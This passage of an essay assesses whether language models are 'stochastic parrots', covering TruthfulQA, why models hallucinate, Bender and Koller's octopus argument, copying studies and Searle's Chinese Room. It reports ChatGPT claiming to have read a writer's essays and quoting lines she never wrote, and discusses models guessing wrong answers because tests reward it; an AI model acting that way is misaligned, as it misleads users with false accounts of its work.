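Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans tested this argument in *TruthfulQA* (2021), more than a year before ChatGPT. They wrote 817 questions that some people would answer with a popular misconception, for example about what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. A model that imitates the web more closely should repeat more misconceptions, so the researchers expected larger models to do worse on these questions, even though larger models do better on most tests. The best model answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people, and the larger models were generally less truthful. The researchers had chosen some of the questions because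 GPT-3 got them wrong, which lowered its score, but the trend also appeared in another family of models.

Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind gave the same reason in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, also in 2021, when they warned that models would produce false information. GPT-3 was already known for making things up, so the warning partly explained a familiar fault. It also correctly predicted that the fault would persist in later systems.

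Adam Kalai and colleagues gave a more exact account in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer one it hasn't learned. Their analysis implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training data contained no errors. This is consistent with McCoy and colleagues' finding that models are much worse at the birthdays of less familiar people.

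Post-training could teach a model to say that it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right averages 0.1 points, more than the 0 for "I don't know". They propose taking points off for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, an answer with probability p of being right averages p − 9(1 − p) points, which is above 0 only if p exceeds 0.9.

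Tests from late 2026 show that models differ widely in how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this as a share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. These differences are large, though small ones would mean little because the models ran at different effort settings.

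A lower guessing rate does not necessarily mean fewer false answers in total. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrong on 60% of the other 10 gives 6 false answers. A model that answers only 40 correctly and guesses wrong on 10% of the other 60 also gives 6.

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) write in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* that models are trained to reproduce the distribution of tokens in text, not to evaluate truth, and that people must therefore check what they produce. The advice is sensible, since even a model that guesses only 4% of the time when it lacks the answer will produce some falsehoods. But all four models produce text by predicting tokens, so token prediction cannot explain why one of them guesses about fifteen times as often as another in that situation. Gemini 4 Argon also shows that a model need not make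 something up whenever it lacks the answer. The claim that falsehoods are inherent in language models therefore holds only if it means that nothing guarantees a true answer, which gives no reason to expect a rate of 4% rather than 59%.

Kalai and colleagues do not think hallucination is inevitable after post-training, because a system can always decline to answer. If they are right, hallucination rates should vary with what developers reward. The late-2026 figures fit this prediction but don't confirm it, because they don't show how each company trained its model.

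### Inputs, direction and size

To predict that GPT-4 would decode rot-13 and fail at rot-12, McCoy and colleagues needed two premises beyond "it's only autocomplete": that a network's estimates are imperfect, and that rot-13 is much more common on the web than rot-12. These premises let them identify the inputs on which a model would do worse. They also predicted that an unlikely answer would hurt performance more than an unlikely question, but they did not derive the figures of 51% and 13%. Bachmann and Nagarajan could derive a figure, 1/d, because they had designed the task and knew which shortcut it allowed.

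LeCun's formula also gives the exact size of the effect, but it does not describe agents that test their work. Its precision made this mistake easy to find. The training goal does not determine whether a program will run the model's code and return the error message, but the formula depends on the unstated assumption that the model gets no such feedback.

When a model fails at a cipher, a critic can still say that we should expect this of autocomplete, and can cite McCoy and colleagues in support. But the critic then also has to expect the same model to do much better when the hidden message is an ordinary sentence, and has to give up the explanation if the model doesn't.

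## The octopus argument and the tasks it said language models could not do

McCoy and colleagues used the training goal to work out where a language model would do worse. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) uses the same goal to argue that such a model cannot learn what words mean, however much text it is trained on. NLU stands for natural language understanding. Bender wrote the paper with Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University in Germany, the year before the "stochastic parrot" paper. It won a prize at a leading conference in their field in July 2020. The paper defines "form", the word Bender still uses when she describes chatbots, and names several tasks that a model trained only on form should fail.

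### From form to meaning

By form Bender and Koller mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions, and I is the set of communicative intents, the things people want to get across or bring about by speaking. M contains the pair (e, i) whenever people can use e to evoke i. For example, M pairs "Open the window!" with the wish that the listener open a certain window. To understand an expression is to work out i from e.

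Listeners work out what a speaker means partly from the standing meaning of the words, which is the same on every occasion, and partly from the situation. If a photographer asks someone "to do a Napoleon", a dictionary will not help much. The listener has to work out that the photographer wants a hand inside the coat. Millière and Buckner connect this with an older philosophical distinction between what a sentence means and what a speaker means by it.

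The argument then has four steps:

1. A language model is a system whose only training task is to predict strings of text.
2. Its training data therefore contain expressions, but not the intents behind them or the things they refer to.
3. Expressions alone do not carry enough information for a learner to work out how they relate to intents, or even to standing meanings.
4. So a language model cannot learn meaning.

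Step 3 does not follow from step 2, because people often infer things that are absent from their data. In *To Dissect an Octopus*, Julian Michael (2020) gives the example of statistical models that recover a hidden process from its visible effects. Somebody who sees only a shop's daily ice cream sales might work out that there are two kinds of day and how long a run of each kind tends to last. But if they knew nothing about ice cream, they would need outside help to learn that one kind is hot.

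Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, draws a similar reply from the history of astronomy. Astronomers could not touch the planets, and Kepler relied heavily on observations that Tycho Brahe had collected. Countless theories fit any set of observations, but a learner who prefers simple theories can still make progress. This shows that passive observation can reveal a great deal of structure. The comparison is less convincing about meaning, because Kepler already knew that his numbers described lights in the sky, and a learner who starts with text alone has no such knowledge.

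Bender and Koller also cite research on children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and babies learning English picked up the sound distinctions of Mandarin from a person in the room but not from a screen. This is good evidence that children do not learn a language just by hearing it, but weaker evidence for step 3, because television has pictures as well as words, so these children had more than form and still did not learn.

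### The octopus on the cable

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English but is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies accurately. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

Bender and Koller think O might manage small talk, which only has to be coherent and friendly. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks for suggestions. O does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but B often answered messages containing similar words with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that. A may accept the reply, though only because she supplies its meaning herself. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon.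 O has no idea what she means, and its failure would reveal the deception if A survived.

Helping A also takes reasoning and creativity, so Bender and Koller add two variants that focus on meaning. In the Java variant, developers train a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub and then ask it to run a program. In the photograph variant, a model learns from English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing connecting the two. It then has to answer questions such as "How many dogs in the picture are jumping?" Bender and Koller call both tests "ridiculous" and say this is the point, because the training data lack what the tasks require.

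### What could count against the argument

Four statements in the paper have consequences that somebody could check:

- A system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test", because it cannot connect its words to the world.
- Such a system could not help A fight off the bear.
- The sum "Three plus five equals" is beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM", or pure language model.
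- A model cannot learn to run programs from code alone, or to match words to photographs when nobody has paired them.

The arithmetic statement is much more definite than the one about a sensitive test. It is about a specific task with one right answer, and it is clear which systems it covers. The statement about a sensitive test doesn't include a particular test or a date, so someone defending it can wait for the next test no matter how many a model passes.

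Bender and Koller tried the bear and the sum on GPT-2 in December 2019. When they entered a plea for help with the bear, the model generated "You're not going to get away with this!" They then wrote a longer prompt in which a survival expert was about to give advice, and printed the first five continuations. One included advice to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. Another included advice for the victim to place the sticks over her head. For "Three plus five equals", four of the five continuations gave the answers seven, six, ten and five, and the other moved on to a story without giving a number.

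Michael objects that GPT-2, as a base model, only continues text. A model that can add could still continue "Three plus five equals" as if it were a line from a novel. Five wrong continuations are therefore weak evidence that a model cannot add, and much weaker evidence that no model of its kind can.

### Three plus five

OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020, less than six months after those trials and shortly before the conference. GPT-3 was over 200 times as large as the version of GPT-2 that Bender and Koller had used. It could do arithmetic with three-digit numbers when the prompt contained a few worked examples. The writer Gwern Branwen gave GPT-3 several of their prompts, and Michael reports that it got the arithmetic right.

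The original GPT-3 was pretrained on text and had no post-training, so it was a pure language model in Bender and Koller's sense, and their statement about arithmetic was wrong. They had hedged it with "we would argue", but they had also given a reason, that sums require a system to interpret language in an external world, "the world of arithmetic".

GPT-3 may only have stored the sums, which is a fair objection to anyone who says that it understood addition. It is not a defense of the statement, because a model that has stored the answer has still learned it from text. Guerzhoy cites a 2023 study in which small transformers learned to add, and concludes that if there are barriers to learning about the world from text, nobody understands them well.

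The bear example is a less definite test. With some coaxing, Branwen got GPT-3 to produce reasonable-sounding advice. Michael was unimpressed, because GPT-3 had probably seen official guidance on bears and Branwen had designed the prompts carefully. A person in A's position would not have time to reword her question. Today's assistants answer such requests without coaxing, but they have had post-training, so they are not the kind of system Bender and Koller were writing about.

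### Translation, with an answer ready for either result

Researchers had recently built translation systems that learned from separate collections of text in two languages, without any translated sentences. This can work because words have similar patterns of use in different languages. "Cat" and "dog" appear in similar contexts in English, and so do "chat" and "chien" in French, so a program can look for the pairing of English and French words that best preserves such similarities.

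Bender and Koller acknowledged that if these systems became as accurate as systems trained on translated sentences, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they suggested that such a result might instead mean that accurate translation does not require a system to understand either language.

The likelihood test shows what this second reading costs. Let T be the thesis that nobody can learn meaning from form alone, and let A be the assumption that accurate translation requires meaning. If T and A are both true, a system trained on form cannot translate accurately. A success therefore rules out the combination, but it does not settle which of the two to give up. Suppose success is equally likely in all the other cases, and an observer starts with independent opinions about T and A:

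| | Before | After a success |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided observer: T | 50% | 17% |
| Undecided observer: A | 80% | 67% |
| Convinced observer: T | 95% | 79% |
| Convinced observer: A | 80% | 17% |

The convinced observer is right to give up A and keep T, as Bender and Koller proposed, but even this observer becomes less sure of T. If a defender says from the start that translation does not need meaning, neither success nor failure at translation is evidence about T.

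Their second reading is defensible, because they published it before the result was known and it fits their definition. A translator turns expressions into other expressions, and neither the input nor the output includes a communicative intent. But the same is true of every task with text as input and output. After GPT-3, a defender of the thesis could say that sums do not require meaning, and after a good answer about the bear, the defender could say the same of bear advice. If the defender can always say this, the thesis no longer gives any reason to expect a text-only system to fail a test conducted in text.

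Language models have since become good translators. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, write that language models translate as well as people or better. The models' success does not quite meet the condition Bender and Koller set, because web text includes pages with translations side by side, but it does show that a system can become a good translator mainly by predicting text.

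### Learning from programs

Colleagues pointed out to Bender and Koller that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which check that a program gives the right output for a given input. Bender and Koller replied that a model could perhaps learn the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to identify and interpret them. The model would then have "partial grounding", meaning some connection between the code and what the code does.

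Michael doubts that developers would have to do this. Suppose a line of code asserts that a function applied to 7 equals some value, and the model has to predict that value. Since programmers mostly write tests that pass, the best way to predict it is to work out what the function returns for 7, even if nobody has told the model that the line is a test.

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, tested a simple case. In Karel, a language for teaching beginners, programs move and turn a robot on a grid and make it pick up or put down markers. They generated 500,000 programs, each six to ten instructions long, and put before each one in the training text five starting grids and the grids that resulted from running it. They trained a transformer from scratch to predict the next token of this text, then gave it sets of five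 new pairs of grids and had it write a program for each set. By the end of training, 92.4% of its programs turned all five starting grids into the right results.

Three-quarters of the way through training, the model's programs were already diverse, but only about 25% of them worked. Most of the improvement in correctness came in the last quarter of training.

The training text never showed the grid halfway through a program. Jin and Rinard tested whether the model tracked these intermediate states anyway by training small classifiers, called probes, to read the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle from the network's internal numbers. The best probe scored about 82%. But if the network merely stored a list of the instructions so far, a probe might compute the robot's position from that list. To test this, they gave the instructions new meanings (for example, "turn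 right" moved the robot forward) and trained new probes to read the positions that would have resulted. If the network stored only a list, the new meanings should have been as easy to read as the old ones. With one type of probe, the score was 79% for the old meanings and 67% for the new ones.

These programs had no loops or conditions, so they were much simpler than typical Java programs. Each came with examples of what it did, and Jin and Rinard did nothing to help the model interpret them. The experiment therefore refutes Bender and Koller's reply about unit tests, at least for simple programs. It does not refute their claim about code without tests, because they would call the examples partial grounding. Present-day coding models don't test that original claim any better, because developers often run the models' code during training and reward the models when it works.

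### A proof about finite evidence

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked how much a learner could in principle learn from unit tests. Their learner can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, and it always gets a true answer. It succeeds if it can represent every expression in a way that lets a program determine, for any context, whether two expressions have the same value.

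The learner can succeed if each expression has the same value everywhere, as "2 + 6" does in arithmetic. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one equal to the expression, then represents the expression by that string's position in the order. "2 + 6" and "5 + 3" both equal "8", so they get the same representation.

If values can depend on context, the learner may fail. In one family of languages, a function compares a number n with a secret number M and returns "true" if n is smaller. M may also be infinite, in which case the function always returns "true". Suppose the learner has tried values of n up to 1,000 and the function returned "true" each time. M could be infinite or it could be 1,001, and those two languages differ from n = 1,001 onward. However many questions the learner asks before it stops, some finite M fits all the answers, so no method works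 for every language in the family.

Merrill and colleagues think this strengthens Bender and Koller's case, and they expect natural language to be harder still, though they don't claim to have proved anything about it. But the obstacle in their example is that the learner has finite evidence about infinitely many possibilities. Someone who could run these programs but not look up M would have the same problem, because each run would print only "true" or "false". They also note that if n has a known maximum, a learner can find what it needs by repeatedly halving the range. For numbers up to a million, that takes about 20 questions. Their definition of success allows no errors, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a model to fail on a program of ordinary size.

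### Photographs without captions

As far as the published work shows, nobody has run the photograph test exactly as Bender and Koller described it, but two studies come close. A network trained on images turns each picture into a list of numbers, much as a language model does with words. In both kinds of network, the numbers for cats are closer to those for dogs than to those for aeroplanes. Schnaus and colleagues used these distances to match pictures with words without any examples of correct pairs.

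They had a program sort pictures of ten kinds of object into ten groups by similarity, then looked for the assignment of words to groups that best preserved the distances. The best combination of networks labelled 51.1% of the pictures correctly, whereas guessing would give 10%. The method was less accurate with more categories. They thought it very unlikely to work for abstract concepts such as freedom of speech, which have no typical picture.

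Matching one image network with one text network is unreliable. In *From Pairwise to Collective*, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) tried it five times with each of 21 pairs of networks, using photographs and captions from which they had removed every matching pair. A trial failed if, on average, more than 5% of captions ranked above the right one for a new photograph. Matching each pair separately failed in 68 of the 105 trials. When they combined all the image networks and all the text networks before matching, no trials failed, and average accuracy on ten image-recognition tests rose from 10.9% to 19.6%.

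An accuracy of 19.6% is low, and none of these systems can count jumping dogs. The conditions were also favourable, because Yin and colleagues used sentences that people had written to describe photographs, and two of their three text networks had learned from more than text prediction. But Bender and Koller went too far when they wrote that the form of English sentences "does not include any information" about which things in the world a speaker might mean. If that were true, no method could match words to photographs better than chance.

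A defender can reply that the photographs provide the grounding, and that a model without them still has no grounding. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) retells the octopus story and argues that findings of this kind undermine the claim that grounding needs explicit sensory supervision. The findings do suggest that the photographs don't need labels, but someone still has to provide the photographs.

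In Michael's version of the story, the octopus has learned from text how all the colour words are ordered from light to dark, from warm to cool and from vivid to washed out, without knowing what any of these terms refers to. It then comes ashore, and A shows it what light, warm and vivid look like. It can now pick out lavender, although nobody has shown it that colour. Michael thinks it learned the word "partly underwater, and partly on land". In an online discussion at the conference, Bender accepted that a "toe hold" outside language, combined with the patterns in text, could in principle take a learner a long way. If so, text may contain most of what a learner needs, even if not all of it.

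### Which models the argument covers

Bender and Koller excluded several kinds of training from their argument:

| What the model learns from | Their position |
|---|---|
| Text alone | It cannot learn meaning |
| Code that includes unit tests | It could conceivably learn meaning, if its developers equip it to interpret the tests |
| Text with photographs, or with records of whether people understood each other | It could conceivably learn meaning, as far as the data reflect what speakers intend |
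| Text, then examples labelled with a relation such as "entailed" | It might learn some aspects of meaning |

GPT-2 and the original GPT-3 belong in the first row, but present-day assistants do not, because they have been post-trained, and many have also learned from images paired with text. Their successes therefore cannot refute the thesis, and nobody can cite the thesis as proof that they do not understand what they write.

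It is also unclear whether any real model belongs in the first row. Ordinary web text contains unit tests, worked sums and summaries marked "tl;dr". Merrill and colleagues point out that plain sentences resemble unit tests too, since people write true sentences more often than they would by chance. A reader can learn from "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" that two descriptions fit the same animal. If a unit test provides partial grounding, a page of true sentences seems to as well. In that case GPT-2 had partial grounding, although Bender and Koller used it as their example of a model without any.

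### Illustration or prediction?

Michael argues that people who ran the bear prompt on GPT-3 had misread the story. On his reading, the octopus illustrates the argument and is not a diagnostic test. Bender and Koller start from the claim that a system lacks meaning and conclude that it would fail some test, rather than inferring a lack of meaning from failure. Bender took a similar view in the conference discussion, where she wrote that the point "isn't really whether O could fool A" but what is missing from the data. Koller, however, agreed with a participant who summarised his and Bender's claim as a prediction, and added that unrestricted conversation would eventually expose a system that had learned only from form.

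Even if the story is only an illustration, test results can still count against the thesis. If a lack of meaning leads a system to fail, then its success is evidence of meaning. As Michael recognises, this evidence is weak, because the claim is only that the system will fail some test, and a model that passes a thousand tests may fail the next one. Each pass still makes the thesis a little less probable, unless its defenders say that passing the test never required meaning.

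Some evidence also supports Bender and Koller. *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models* (2026) tested how models use words such as "a" and "the". Thirty models combined these words with nouns as flexibly as people do, but only two of them also passed a test of whether they used the words for the right purpose in a conversation. This is what we would expect if models learn form much more easily than function. But one of the two, RoBERTa, learned from text alone, so a text-only model can at least pass this test of function.

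In a chapter of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Christopher Potts and colleagues concluded that scepticism about what future models might understand could be premature. They knew of no decisive reason to think either that such models could achieve understanding or that they could not.

A defender can also drop every prediction about tasks and keep the thesis as a claim about meaning. Michael thinks this is the more valuable way to read the paper. He uses facts as an example: what people tend to write overlaps with the truth, but also with common beliefs, news reports and school lessons, so someone who wants true answers from a model has to make truth the standard, for example by further training. Even a model that answered every question correctly might do so without any intention of telling the truth.

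On this reading, GPT-3's ability to do arithmetic does not count against the thesis, which never depended on models failing at it. But Bender and Koller wrote that dealing with the bear "requires the ability to map accurately between words and real-world entities". If O sends A a workable plan and she drives the bear away, either O had that ability or the task did not require it. A defender who says the task did not require it can still maintain that O does not know what a bear is, but will need an argument that does not rely on O giving bad advice.

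## "Stochastic parrot" as a claim about understanding rather than ability

In March 2021, Bender used the octopus paper's distinction between form and meaning again in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which was mostly about whether language models were becoming too big. She and her colleagues cited an estimate that developing and training one model had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, when an average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. They warned that web text overrepresents the views of people who already have power, and that developers were collecting more of it than anyone could check. They also thought the race for high test scores was drawing researchers away from better ideas. They wanted developers to weigh these problems before starting, and to collect only as much data as they could document.

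The paper became famous partly because Google reportedly dismissed two of its authors, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, after its criticism alarmed the company. *Unsafe AI for Education*, an interview with Bender, gives this account of the dismissals (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025). The phrase in the paper's title then spread much further than its argument about carbon or documentation. The American Dialect Society chose it as the AI-related word of the year for 2023, ahead of "ChatGPT".

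### The sentence and its context

The phrase first appears in the body of the paper at the end of a passage about readers. According to Bender and colleagues, people who talk to each other have something they want to convey, share some common ground, and keep track of what the other person is thinking. Readers do this even with a stranger's text, by building a partial picture of the writer. A language model, they argue, produces text without any intent to communicate and without a picture of the world or of what its reader is thinking. Their reason is that its training data contained no examples of one person conveying thoughts to another. The meaning readers find in it is therefore an illusion they produce themselves. The paper describes a model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities of how they combine,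 "without any reference to meaning".

The artist and critic Eryk Salvaggio (2026), who sympathises with the paper, goes through this passage line by line. He sees an easy objection to the remark about training data, since the web is full of people sharing thoughts with listeners. He answers that the data preserve only the wording of those exchanges, not the intentions behind them. He has more trouble with the claim about the reader's state of mind, because companies now train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, which fits the text to an imagined reader.

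"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" was written before most of that training existed. It defines a language model as a system trained to predict strings, as Bender and Koller had, so on a strict reading its "stochastic parrot" sentence doesn't cover today's assistants. In a 2026 piece headlined "No, AI is not a stochastic parrot", Mitchell applies the phrase to language models but not to the larger AI systems that companies build around them. Bender still applies it to chatbots.

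### Bender's replies to her critics

In May 2026 Bender published *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, a Medium essay responding to five years of argument about the phrase. She maintains that "stochastic parrot" is a description of language models, not an empirical hypothesis. If so, nobody can have disproved it, and people who complain that it is unfalsifiable have misunderstood what kind of statement it is.

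This reply passes the check about the record, one of the four described earlier. Bender had already called the phrase "just a description" when Costello and colleagues interviewed her in October 2024, so she did not invent the reply in response to the achievements of 2026. There is little to check on the other three, because a bare description predicts no outcome and so leaves no derivation to examine and no failed prediction to explain. The reply is a good answer to anyone who claims that a new proof has refuted the "stochastic parrot" description.

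The claim that a language model works "without any reference to meaning" could be false, because it depends on what happens inside the model. In 2021 Bender and colleagues offered test results as evidence for it. They wrote that no language understanding was taking place, "as can be shown by careful manipulation of the test data" to remove accidental clues. One study they cited, by Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao in 2019, tested BERT, a Google model, on choosing the unstated premise of an argument. BERT got up to 77% right, but it relied heavily on words such as "not", which appeared more often in the correct choices. When Niven and Kao rebalanced the data so that these words no longer helped, BERT did about as well as guessing.

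This was good evidence that BERT did not understand the arguments. But by the likelihood test, if failing the rebalanced test makes understanding less probable, passing it must make understanding more probable, if only slightly. Bender can say that no test result bears on the description, but then she cannot cite Niven and Kao's result as support for it.

She also replies that the phrase does not rate models' ability. The paper largely supports this. It asks what anyone would have learned if a large model could "cheat its way through tests" of understanding, so it allows for models that pass. It also says that language models succeed only on tasks "that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form", which sounds like a limit on ability. That claim has a date and follows from the paper's account of training, but it fails the check for a definite outcome because the paper does not say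 which tasks cannot be approached that way.

If "stochastic parrot" implies no level of ability, people can't use it to dismiss an achievement. Like "it's just statistics", it gives no reason to call a success or a failure unsurprising.

The other common objection is that parrots repeat things and language models write new sentences. Bender replies that "stochastic" already covers this, since a stochastic parrot remixes its material. Something is stochastic if chance decides each case but the long-run frequencies are fixed. *In defense of stochastic parrots* explains the word with a hand of poker, where nobody knows which two cards a player will get, but anyone can calculate that the chance of a pair of aces is 1 in 221. The 2021 sentence supports this reply too. It describes stitching sequences together, so Bender and her coauthors plainly expected new combinations.

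The claim that a model stitches together pieces of its training data is hard to test without knowing how large the pieces are. If they are whole paragraphs, the model's output will contain long passages from the training data, and researchers can look for them. If they are single tokens, every possible text is a remix, including *Hamlet*, so calling a text a remix rules out nothing. The 2021 paper did not specify a size. New sentences therefore do not refute the phrase "stochastic parrot", but the phrase did not lead anyone to expect a particular number of them, and a novel proof would count as a remix as easily as a garbled one.

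### How much do models copy?

N-gram novelty, the share of a text's n-word sequences that never occur in the training data, tests the version with long pieces. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) illustrates it with letters instead of words. If a model writes "lloyd" and the training data contain "llo" but no "y", then one of the five letters is new, as are two of the four pairs ("oy" and "yd"), two of the three triples (all but "llo"), and both four-letter sequences. Longer sequences are always at least as likely to be new, so a novelty figure means little without the figure for human writing to compare it with.

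*How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) made that comparison. For models trained on Wikipedia articles, the results were as follows:

| Length of sequence | New in human text | New in the models' text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 words | 6% | 2% to 3% |
| 3 words | 31% | 17% to 22% |
| 5 words | More than in the models' text | More than half |
| Over 6 words | Less than in the models' text | Almost all |

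The models used fewer new word pairs than people do, but their longer sequences were more often new than people's. GPT-2 also occasionally copied very long passages, some over 1,000 words. The 2024 study, which used other models and a much larger collection of text, found the reverse pattern. Its models' short sequences were more often new than people's, but their sequences of more than four words were less often new. Novelty was lower in larger models and in models set to favor the most likely words.

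These findings conflict on whether models copy more than people do, but both are inconsistent with the idea that models mainly paste together long passages. They can't show much more, because a program that picked words at random would score close to 100% for novelty on five-word sequences while writing nonsense.

Skill-Mix is a more informative test because the new text also has to be right. Dingli Yu and colleagues introduced it in a 2023 paper of the same name. They listed about a hundred language skills, such as metaphor and red herring, and a hundred topics. They picked a topic and a few skills at random, then asked a model for a few sentences on that topic that showed all of the skills. In one example the topic was duelling, and the skills were self-serving bias, metaphor, everyday physics, and reasoning from most members of a group to one member. GPT-4 wrote a speech in which a duellist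 calls his victory as certain as an object's fall to the ground, infers that he is nimble because most duellists of his reputation are, and says that only uneven ground could make him lose.

A hundred skills can be combined into about 75 million sets of five, and pairing each set with one of a hundred topics gives about 7.5 billion different requests. To illustrate why copying becomes unlikely, suppose each skill appears in one short passage in 50, and the topic in one in 10,000. If they occur independently, about one passage in 3 trillion contains all five skills and the topic. A training set of a trillion tokens holds about 20 billion passages of 50 tokens, so the chance that it contains a suitable passage is under 1%.

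Most models that Yu and colleagues tried could combine only two or three skills, but GPT-4 sometimes combined five. Yu and colleagues took this as a sign that GPT-4 had gone beyond the behaviour of a stochastic parrot. One weakness in their case is that skills in real writing do not occur independently, since someone who writes one metaphor is more likely to write another figure of speech. Another is that language models did most of the grading, and people checked only samples.

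Bender can accept the whole result and call the duellist's speech a remix, but "haphazardly" is harder to defend. A process that combined pieces haphazardly would seldom satisfy five independent requirements in three sentences, so GPT-4's successes are much more likely if something in the model coordinates the pieces. A defender could answer that this coordination is part of the "probabilistic information about how they combine". That is possible, but information rich enough to produce a duellist with a self-serving excuse is far from what most people picture when they hear "parrot".

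### Other things people mean by the phrase

People now use "stochastic parrot" to make several claims, including that language models copy text. The table lists the main claims and the evidence that would count against each.

| What the speaker may mean | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| The model pastes together passages from its data | New text that meets demanding requirements |
| Its behaviour depends only on surface patterns, such as which words occur together | Success on tasks where surface patterns are no help, or signs of something deeper inside the network |
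| Its skills are brittle | Equally good results on altered problems |
| It cannot take in anything after training | Correct use of new information in the prompt |
| It lacks the inner process that reasoning requires | Depends on which process the speaker requires |
| It has no aims or intentions of its own | Depends on what counts as having them |
| Nobody answers for what it writes | A person or company that accepts responsibility |
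| It has no experiences | No agreed test exists |

Researchers have tested the claims in the first four rows. The fourth was doubtful from the beginning, because GPT-3 could already learn a new task from examples in its prompt before the 2021 paper appeared. The cipher experiments showed that brittleness varies from task to task. The claims about inner processes and aims become testable once the speaker names a process that researchers could look for. The claim about responsibility concerns law and business, so examination scores are not relevant to it.

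A person can reasonably hold any of these views, but someone who says that a model only copies can't answer Skill-Mix by saying that the model still has no experiences. Groups with little in common can also agree that models are stochastic parrots, even if one worries about who bears the consequences of the models' mistakes and another thinks the mistakes will never stop.

Some critics of the phrase avoid this by choosing a single reading. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) defines the "strong stochastic parrot hypothesis" as the view that surface patterns and co-occurrence statistics ultimately explain what a model does. It presents evidence against this view from tasks modelled on invented languages, where a model cannot rely on familiar phrases. The hypothesis is testable, but its definition also includes "similar symbolic patterns". Unless somebody specifies how similar the patterns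 must be, a determined defender could count a good deal as similar.

*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) objects to the phrase on different grounds. It grants that a model may lack any underlying understanding of the concepts it uses, but argues that such a model can still reason, because a system can learn to reason by imitating people who reason successfully and then refining the result.

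Researchers also disagree about whether a chatbot's output has meaning of its own, and so whether it can be true. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Spain and Anthropic's chatbot Claude answers "Madrid is the capital of Spain". According to the 2021 paper, readers supply the meaning themselves. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, argue that the sentence means what it always means in English, because the conventions of the language determine its meaning, whatever produced the words. They do not think this requires the chatbot to have intentions or a mind.

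Their main example is a conversation that seems to support Bender. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help choose which of her essays to send to a literary agent. It called one of them "a stunning piece", assured her that it was reading every word, and quoted lines that she had never written. It had not read the essays. Those assurances can be false only if they meant something. If Stone and Stojnić are right, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" was wrong that the text is meaningless but may still be right that the model doesn't understand it. Meaningfulness would then be a poor measure of a chatbot's ability, since ChatGPT's answers to Guinzburg were fully meaningful but worthless.

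### Two older arguments that conceded the behaviour

Philosophers had argued decades earlier that a machine could converse perfectly and understand nothing. The best-known version of this argument is John Searle's Chinese Room, from 1980. Searle imagines himself in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, which he cannot read. He looks up the shapes of the characters, copies out the characters the book prescribes, and passes them back. The people outside find his answers as good as a Chinese speaker's, but he doesn't know what the questions or the answers mean. Since he has done everything a computer following the same rules would do, he concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

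Many readers replied that Searle is only one part of the system, and that he, the book and the slips together might understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the book and do all the work in his head, and he still wouldn't understand a word. The dispute remains unsettled. More important for this question, Searle assumed from the start that the machine's answers were perfect. A chatbot that speaks faultless Chinese therefore doesn't count against his argument, and nobody can cite him as having expected it to make mistakes.

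Ned Block's 1981 thought experiment, introduced earlier as "Blockhead", takes the concession even further. Block imagines programmers writing down every sensible conversation that fits into an hour of typing. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It would pass any typed test of that length. Block wrote that it nevertheless has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it.

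Nobody could build the machine, for the same reason that no language model can hold a table of counts for every prompt. Block needed it only to be logically possible, because he was attacking the idea that good conversation is intelligence by definition. His argument doesn't show that a system small enough to build could converse well without intelligence.

Both philosophers openly conceded that a machine could perform well without understanding. Their arguments came early enough to count as predictions, but neither philosopher named a task that a machine would fail or claimed to. Anyone who uses "stochastic parrot" in their sense should be as relaxed as they were about the next impressive result, though it would also be odd to say that the Chinese Room argument predicted it.

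### Two ways to explain away a mind

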